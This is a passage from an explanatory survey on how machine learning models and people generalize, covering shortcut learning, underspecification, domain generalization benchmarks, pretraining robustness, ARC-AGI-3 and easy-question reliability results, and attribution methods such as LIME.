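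The techniques against overfitting can't explain much of it either, since accuracy fell by only about three points without them. The structure of the network made a larger difference. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with three layers of 512 units and no special design for images. It fitted the true training labels perfectly too, but got only 52.39% of new pictures right. Many rules fit the training pictures perfectly, and how well a network generalizes depends on which one it learns.

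### A preference instead of a limit

Wilson argues that older mathematics can account for this, using what he calls soft inductive biases, which favor some rules over others without excluding any. For example, he fits a curve with powers of $x$ up to the 150th, with a penalty that grows with the power. If the data points lie on a straight line, the result is a straight line, because the higher powers add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the points are pure noise, the curve bends to pass through all of them. Like Zhang and colleagues' networks, this learner can memorize nonsense and still generalize from data that have a pattern.

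A version of the earlier bound describes such preferences. Before seeing any data, someone assigns each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule then satisfies

$$\text{error}(h) \;\le\; \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

The bound no longer depends on the number of rules, only on the weight of the chosen one. Suppose the weight halves with every bit needed to describe the rule, and there are 50,000 training pictures. A rule that takes 1,000 bits and makes no training errors has an error rate of at most about 8%, with 95% confidence. A rule that stores 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, and its bound is above 100%. So this bound, unlike the one based on capacity, distinguishes a network that has found a pattern from one that has memorized noise.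 Real networks compress less well than the 1,000-bit rule, but Wilson cites a 2022 result that bounds the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, but they deny that it explains why neural networks generalize. The number of bits needed to describe a rule depends on the language used, and a suitable language can make almost any single rule short. The bound is therefore informative only if the rules that fit real data are short in the chosen language, which is a claim about the data. Wilson replies partly by citing evidence that both neural networks and real-world data tend toward short descriptions.

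The two positions are closer than they seem. The bound can certify a particular network after training, but explaining why training so often produces a network that passes still depends on an observation about the world. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that the data may be simple partly because of how people collect and organize them. If so, data that nobody has organized might not be as simple.

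Even with a preference for short rules, new cases still need to come from the same distribution as the training cases. The preference may even worsen performance after a shift, because "the lower half is green" is surely much shorter than any description of a cow's build. The same preference that keeps a network from memorizing noise can therefore lead it to identify cows by the color of the ground.

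### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many apparently separate failures of neural networks stem from shortcut learning. They use "shortcut" to mean the whole decision rule, not only the cue it relies on.

Their own demonstration used small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them: the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A standard network with three fully connected layers, trained on these pictures, easily classified new ones with the same arrangement. When tested on pictures in which location no longer predicted the category, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the location rule. People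 would normally go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favored shape over the other rules.

Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it looks for the same local patterns all over a picture. Its design assumes that an object stays the same when it moves. Such a network can still take other shortcuts. For example, standard image networks rely heavily on texture, and they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

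Shortcuts in real applications can be harder to spot. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it fairly well without learning much about the disease.

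Animals take shortcuts as well. Rats in one maze experiment seemed to have remarkable color vision until researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint. The rats and the networks both solved the task they were given, but the researchers wrongly assumed that success required a particular ability. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data. They also doubted that larger datasets alone would remove shortcuts, since a large dataset can have the same systematic biases as a small one. Broad pretraining has since brought real gains, however.

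### Fifty networks with the same score

In the cow example, the shortcut got a better training score once shapes were hard to read, whereas with the stars and moons, no rule scored better than the others. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this second situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Underspecification means that the training data and test score support several different rules equally well. Which rule the network learns can then depend on details that nobody meant to be important.

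D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns: the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only this difference. Suppose the growth rate is 0.25 per day. A disease with $\beta = 1.25$ and $D = 1$ fits, and so does one with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 20$. At the peak, the first infects about 2% of the population and the second about 53%. More accurate counts from the same early weeks would hardly help to tell the two apart, but knowing how long patients stay infectious would. They note that epidemiologists do use such outside knowledge.

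D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details such as a network's starting weights. The researchers tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on severely corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

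| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs also barely predicted its score on the corrupted ones, so anyone who used the usual test to choose one of the 50 networks for pixelated photographs would in effect have chosen at random.

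The effect varies greatly with the type of shift. On ObjectNet, the average scores hardly varied, but any two networks gave different answers for about 51% of the photographs, compared with 16% for ordinary ones. Some of that disagreement is unsurprising, since networks that are wrong three-quarters of the time can give many different wrong answers. The larger problem on most of these tests is the low average, which choosing a better seed would not fix. Underspecification explains why the failures are hard to predict, but it explains less about why they happen.

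The unpredictability can still matter in practice. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the random starting values. The copies differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. A clinic with the new camera could not have told from the standard results which copy to install. Later researchers found that networks that judged strings of parentheses were similarly split between rules.

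### Whether special training methods help

Data from several sources might identify the right rule when data from one source can't. Arjovsky and colleagues had proposed looking for what stays constant between sources, and other researchers developed dozens of methods with the same aim, in a field called domain generalization. In a typical test, researchers train a network on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then check how well it classifies sketches.

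Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) suspected that many of the reported gains came from uneven comparisons. They built a common test called DomainBed, with seven collections of images, and used it to compare eight special methods with ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training examples regardless of where they came from. All nine got the same network designs and the same number of attempts at finding good settings. The researchers repeated the whole study three times, for a total of 45,900 networks.

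No special method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average when the settings were chosen the same way. Ordinary training, done carefully, also outperformed all previously published results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that their results don't refute the earlier work, since some of the methods might improve with better tuning.

The choice of settings was itself important. Every method has settings, such as how strongly to penalize differences between sources, and researchers have to choose them without seeing the new domain. One of the seven collections contains handwritten digits, and the link between their color and label changes between domains. The table compares ordinary training with Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimization, and with CORAL, which makes the statistics of a network's internal features similar across domains.

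| Method | Average over seven collections, settings chosen on training domains | Colored digits, settings chosen on training domains | Colored digits, settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

Invariant risk minimization's large advantage on the colored digits disappears unless labeled examples from the test domain guide the choice of hyperparameters. The method can find a rule that holds in both the training and test domains, but recognizing that rule requires labels from the test domain. This requirement is the practical counterpart of the term $\lambda$ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

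Part of the strength of ordinary training came from randomly cropping, flipping or recoloring the training pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as a way of removing features, because a network can't rely on a color that keeps changing. It works if the chosen alterations happen to remove the misleading cues. A person who chooses to vary the colors is in effect giving the network a very simple piece of background knowledge, that color doesn't make an animal a cow.

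More recent results are mixed. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared several of the same methods on Spawrious, a set of artificial pictures of dogs whose backgrounds change between training and test. In the hard version, models trained the ordinary way classified 77.4% of the test pictures correctly. Four established methods scored between 64.7% and 76.8%, with invariant risk minimization the lowest. In the easy version, the same four beat ordinary training by two to three percentage points.

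In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird in training but not in the test. On the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, the special methods reached about 84% to 86%, while ordinary training averaged 24% and varied widely between runs. But the comparison was uneven, because ordinary training drew its pictures at random and the other methods sampled evenly across environments or groups, which by itself makes the background a less reliable cue. The results don't separate the effect of the sampling from that of the methods.

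Medina and colleagues' own method did better than ordinary training on the hard dog pictures too, with 82.2% correct overall. It trains a second network to recognize the background and penalizes the main network for relying on the same parts of the picture. It needs a background label for every training picture, so someone has to know in advance that the background is the misleading cue.

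## Background knowledge in people and in pretrained models, 2010 to 2026

People come to new situations with expectations about objects, causes and purposes, so they usually don't need to be told that the background of a picture is a misleading cue. Researchers have measured how much these expectations help by preventing people from using them and by prompting people to use them.

### A video game without familiar objects

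In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and opens a door. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. They then made altered versions of the game, each of which kept players from using one kind of background knowledge but left the shortest solution unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version.

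| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain colored blocks instead of recognizable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
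| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Colored blocks everywhere, most of them decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of this visual knowledge hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were shown as plain colored blocks, only 42 of 120 players did, since they couldn't tell by looking that one block opened the other. But more general expectations mattered more than knowing what a key is for. Players lost the most time when they could no longer assume that a distinct object is worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike.

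The 20-minute average for the last version may be too low, because many players gave up before finishing. The researchers then more than doubled the pay to encourage people to continue. Many participants said they could finish only by memorizing the route.

Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a program that learns by trial and error and gets a bonus for reaching situations it couldn't predict. The full game was too hard for the program, so they used a smaller one. People finished it in under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses, while the program needed about 4 million. When the researchers replaced the familiar pictures with unfamiliar textures, people needed about 6,500 key presses. The program still needed about 4 million, because it had no expectations about princesses or fire to begin with.

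Hiding visual similarity did slow the program, which then needed nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, whose design in effect builds in the assumption that things that look alike are alike. This assumption is a small part of the knowledge that people have.

The experiment doesn't explain all of the human advantage, since people were still about 600 times as efficient as the program in the altered small game. They still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys in the fully disguised game, they found it extremely hard to finish, even though they had played hundreds of rounds of an earlier version.

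Background knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and walked straight to her. Reaching her ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What happens when people explain

People don't always use the knowledge they have, and asking them to explain something is one way to get them to use it. Since the late 1980s, education studies had found that students who explain material to themselves do better on new problems. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) tested one possible reason, that explaining leads people to look for a pattern that covers every case.

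In one experiment, 150 people studied eight drawings of robots, four labeled "glorp" and four labeled "drent". Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape sorted six of the eight correctly. The feet were a subtler clue but sorted all eight. Every glorp had pointy feet and every drent had flat feet, though the exact shape differed on every robot. Half of the participants spent 50 seconds per robot explaining why it might belong to its group, and the other half spent the same time describing it.

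| Difference that participants reported | Explained (75 people) | Described (75 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feet, which sort all eight robots | 26 | 6 |
| Body shape, which sorts six of the eight | 14 | 40 |
| Anything else | 35 | 29 |

Body shape, like ground color in the cow photographs, is easy to see and usually indicates the right category. The people who explained were more likely to stop relying on it, and they were also better at sorting robots with foot shapes they had never seen. Attention to feet alone can't account for this, since the people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than those who explained. The people who described also had a better memory for most of the robots.

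In a second experiment, all participants knew that a sorting test would follow, and the comparison group thought aloud instead of describing. The feet rule was found by 48 of 120 explainers and 16 of the 120 people who thought aloud. Explaining clearly helped, but most explainers still missed the rule in both experiments.

These participants had to produce their own explanations, which depended on what they already knew. Williams and Lombrozo (2013) showed this in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, using 407 students and a new set of eight robots that could all be sorted by either their feet or their antennae. Some students saw the nonsense labels and others saw "outdoor" and "indoor", which a student could connect with feet suited to rough or smooth ground.

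Students who both explained and saw the meaningful labels were the most likely to discover the feet rule. Neither explaining nor meaningful labels alone significantly increased its discovery. With nonsense labels, explaining mostly helped students find the antenna rule instead. Explainers were no more likely than the others to find both rules, so explaining directed their search toward one satisfying pattern rather than making them more thorough. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning*, a later study, also attributes at least part of the benefit of explaining to coming up with the right hypothesis.

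This habit is harmful when the pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, had people sort descriptions of ten vehicles into two groups, with up to 15 rounds of practice. One group mostly had features suited to cold climates, and the other mostly had features suited to hot ones. In the misleading version, two of the ten vehicles broke this pattern in every round. Each vehicle also had a unique color, so people could get a perfect score by memorizing each color's group.

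In that version, 52% of the people who explained never reached a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned the climate pattern better than the people who thought aloud, but learned the colors worse. In a second experiment, about which people give to charity, explainers again made more mistakes when the patterns had exceptions, especially on the exceptions, and still did so after several rounds of correction.

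Whether this counts as a failure depends on which vehicles come next. If the next vehicle has a new color, the memorized colors are useless and the climate pattern is probably the better guess. Williams and colleagues similarly note that ignoring exceptions can help when observations are noisy. But in their experiment the same vehicles kept coming back, and the broad pattern was wrong about two of them every time.

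### Where people generalize badly

Thalmann and Schulz (2025) reviewed this kind of evidence to ask whether people generalize as well as researchers often assume. They describe people as using simple rules, similarity to remembered examples, and abstract patterns. Even seven-month-old infants use abstract patterns. After hearing syllables in the order ABA, they recognize the same order in new syllables.

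But people also prefer simple rules when those rules are wrong. In a 2014 experiment that the review describes, people and rats learned to sort items into two groups. In one version a single feature determined the group, and in the other the learner had to combine two features. People and rats learned both versions equally well. On new items, the rats did about as well as before in both versions, but people did substantially worse in the two-feature version. Apparently the rats judged by overall similarity, while people looked for a simple rule even in the version that had none.

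Other failures follow the same pattern. People asked to learn a curved relationship tend to learn a straight line instead, and when a different feature becomes relevant, they struggle to stop using the old one. Long practice on one memory task improves performance on that task but hardly improves it on very similar ones.

Thalmann and Schulz attribute much of this to people first using what they already know to decide which features could matter, then learning about those features. People learn quickly if that guess is right and slowly if it is wrong. A neural network can use any regularity in its data without first guessing which features matter. This helps when the true pattern is complicated, but it also lets the network pick up irrelevant regularities, such as the color of the grass. Ilievski and colleagues similarly contrast people, who form abstract concepts from a few cases, with statistical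 learners, which need many examples but can handle far more data.

So the human advantage is largely limited to situations that resemble the world people grew up in. This suggests that training machines on more varied data would improve them.

### Pretraining on broad data

Pretraining means training a model on large, varied data, such as text and pictures from the web, before giving it a particular task. The model can pick up background knowledge this way without anyone writing a domain theory.

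It is hard to measure how much this helps on unfamiliar inputs, because a better network usually does better on everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 networks and found that accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test predicted accuracy on differently collected photographs fairly closely. They therefore measured effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy above what in-distribution accuracy predicts:

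$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to ordinary networks. Suppose networks that score 76% on ImageNet usually score 33% on a harder set of photographs. A network that scores 76% and 40% then has an effective robustness of seven points. If networks that score 80% on ImageNet usually score 37% on the harder set, a network with those scores has an effective robustness of zero, even though it scores higher than the typical 76% network on both tests.

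For years, hardly anything produced large effective robustness. Then Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI presented CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. It could then classify a photograph by choosing the best-fitting phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", without training on ImageNet's labels.

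On ImageNet, the best version of CLIP scored 76.2%, the same as ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. On sketches, the scores were 60.2% and 25.2%. If ResNet-101 is typical of networks with its ImageNet score, CLIP's effective robustness on ObjectNet was about 40 points. Fitting a classifier on top of CLIP to ImageNet's training photographs raised CLIP's ImageNet score by about nine points but slightly lowered its average score on the shifted tests.

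CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, including its use of language, its training method and the size of its data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, varied these separately. They attributed the gain in robustness mainly to the diversity of the training pictures and found that language supervision by itself added little or nothing.

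The test pictures may no longer have been unfamiliar. A sketch is out-of-distribution for a network trained on photographs, but the web is full of sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on web pictures from which they had removed drawings and other renditions, and found that much of the advantage on such pictures disappeared. Broad pretraining had made fewer things unfamiliar, which is very useful in practice, but it had done less to improve how a network handles things that are new to it.

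### Games that no model has seen

Testing that ability requires tasks that aren't on the web. The ARC Prize Foundation, a research organization, has designed a series of such tests, but the earlier ones became less informative over time. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation suspects that training data had come to cover the puzzles in its first two tests. Those puzzles are grids of numbers that stand for colors. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think such grids without mentioning the test or the colors, the model's reasoning still referred to the right color for each number.

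The third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They allowed only basic expectations, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things act with a purpose. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

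Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games in this sense, which doesn't mean that a typical person would solve all of them.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who completed the same level. The foundation divides the human baseline by the model's number of actions and squares the result, so a model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, a model that matched the human baseline on the first level and then got stuck would score about 6.7%.

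In March 2026 the best models fell far short of even that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. These models had no tools, and their only record of earlier turns was what they had written in their replies.

The foundation also tested setups that people had built to help a model play. A team at Duke University developed one using three of the public games. It let the model run code to search its record of past moves. With this setup, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that hand-built setups don't carry over from games their designers have seen to games they haven't. The results don't quite show that, because neither game was among the team's three. They do show that the model could handle at least one such game with the right support,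 and that success in one new game was a poor predictor of success in another.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a very different result. ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. In its standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. In the provider's setup, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning, and software condenses the history when it gets long.

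| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% |

The November figures in the right-hand column come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the setup. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's statement that the 100% run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and also gives the score on the standard setup. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, so its 97.7% presumably comes from the provider's setup.

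The two setups differ in what the model can remember, and neither gives it information about a particular game. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With notes alone, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% across six levels of reasoning effort. With its earlier reasoning available, it scored at least 96.7% at every level. A person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so the provider's setup seems a fair test of whether a model can learn new rules. The standard score also depends on whether the model can write down everything it will need, which is a different ability that matters for long tasks.

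GPT-6 Astra also played efficiently. On 96% of levels in the provider's setup, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. Once a model had worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people did. ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need much more exploration than people.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it went. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was an ordered list of changes to colored mechanisms. When ARC Prize also let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

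This resembles the domain theories of the 1980s, except that people had to write those in advance, while Astra wrote its own after a few moves. In the standard setup, Astra carries only its notes from one turn to the next, so they must affect how it plays. But the notes were evidently incomplete, since its scores were much higher when it also kept its hidden reasoning.

The games are still a narrow kind of unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorizing them, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar ones, which ARC Prize suspects happened with its earlier tests. The improvement is also far from universal. In *Results*, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, tested in November, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

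Even so, the results contradict the foundation's claim in the spring that models' reasoning is tied to what they know in a way that human reasoning isn't. Dubey and colleagues' players took eleven times as long when the screen no longer matched their expectations, so people's reasoning also depends on background knowledge. By the autumn, the best models could learn new games at least as efficiently as people who had that knowledge.

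### Easy questions, asked again and again

A system can do well on new and difficult tasks and still make mistakes on easy ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested for such mistakes with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, and the four questions in each family test the same skill with different details.

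The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. They reported ordinary accuracy and a much stricter measure, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
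| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and at random, it would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time. It does better because it gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

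Models failed similar questions together less often than one might expect. When one of the better models failed in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed only one and got the other three right every time. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while all the models together made only 11 mistakes on the other three. Someone who had watched a model answer those three would have had little reason to expect it to fail the fourth.

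About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow. More reasoning did little to help on vision tasks. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only three on vision tasks.

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) altered silhouettes of animals so that the local details stayed the same but the overall arrangement was wrong. This made the animals harder for people to recognize, but not for the networks. The result shows that a network can score well on ordinary pictures while processing shape differently from people. The networks they tested are several generations older than the models in Kelly and colleagues' test, so the result can't explain the recent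 errors.

In about 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. Broad background knowledge caused these mistakes, much as the princess misled the players of Dubey and colleagues' game.

### How much of the gap remains

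Kelly and colleagues didn't show that people are reliable on easy questions and models aren't. They gave people only the first question in each family, once, and people got 90.8% of those right. If errors were random, someone with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since people's errors may also cluster on certain questions, but nobody measured it.

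The selection of questions also favored people. At least one earlier model had failed each question at least once, and the researchers kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its first question. Even so, the best models had higher single-try accuracy than the human testers. These results and those from ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the view that the gap is closing is largely right about average performance, at least for the strongest models.

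The stronger evidence for a remaining difference is that people and models tend to get different kinds of questions wrong. On the original pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks, at 76%. The 18 models, tested on the final questions, had the opposite order, with 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Someone who judges a model by what they find easy will therefore tend to trust it on the wrong tasks, such as counting objects or reading text in a picture, which are among the easiest for people and among the hardest for the models.

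## Showing people why a model decided, 2016 to 2026

If people misjudge a model because they assume it works as they do, it might help to show them what it bases its decisions on. The most common tool is an attribution map, which gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much it influenced the model's output. For a photograph, the scores usually appear as colors laid over the image. If the colors highlight the grass around a cow and not the cow itself, a viewer has reason to expect that the model will have trouble recognizing a cow on a beach.

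### A simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that works with any classifier, because it only needs to change the input and observe the output. For a photograph, it goes through these steps:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches grayed out.
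3. Run the model on every copy and record its output, such as the probability of "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the output by adding up one number for each visible patch, using only a few patches.

The numbers in the formula are the explanation. The fit minimizes

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

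where $f(z)$ is the model's output for copy $z$, $g(z)$ is the formula's prediction, and $\pi(z)$ is the copy's weight.

Suppose a picture has three patches, showing an animal, snow and trees. The model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 for the whole picture, 0.85 without the animal, 0.20 without the snow and 0.90 without the trees. If these effects simply add up, LIME assigns 0.70 to the snow, 0.05 to the animal and zero to the trees.

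The formula describes the model only near this picture, and only in terms of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia pictures "retro". The tint belongs to the whole picture rather than to particular patches, so no choice of patches can explain the label. The formula can also fit badly if the patches interact in complicated ways, though a large error would reveal this. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten known features for any input, it recovered over 90% of those features.

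Other methods use the network's internal calculations. The simplest computes the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, as Thrun and Mitchell did for their networks' inputs in the 1990s. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the output.

### Snow, a source tag and letters on X-rays

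Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether such explanations expose a shortcut. They chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

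Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same pictures, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so looking a second time may have caused part of the change. The students also knew about this kind of problem, and snow is easy to recognize.

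Another of their experiments measured how two classifiers performed on unfamiliar data. Both had learned to tell messages in an online forum about atheism from those in a forum about Christianity. One relied heavily on accidental cues, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them from the atheism forum. The researchers had removed many such cues from the other classifier's training data.

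| Classifier | Accuracy on forum messages | Accuracy on new web pages about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who chose by the usual test score would pick the wrong classifier. Most online workers with only basic knowledge of religion picked the right one after seeing which words mattered in six messages. Other workers improved the bad classifier by marking words to delete. They didn't need to understand machine learning to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on web pages the workers had never seen.

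In these cases the researchers knew about the shortcut beforehand. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported one that nobody had noticed in a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. The researchers compared an older type of image classifier with a deep neural network. Both recognized horses well, but the maps for the older classifier highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where a small tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier's output for "horse" dropped sharply, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

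The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), it was reading the questioners' faces.

For the deep network, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference. But this network also had a shortcut. It recognized some airplanes by the strips, usually plain blue, that were added at the edges to make their pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this with a program that groups similar maps, so that a person can examine a few typical ones instead of thousands. They had already inspected maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand and missed it.

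The best-known medical case dates from the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers built many networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt typical networks and trained them on the usual data. The X-rays without COVID-19 all came from one American hospital, while the X-rays with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

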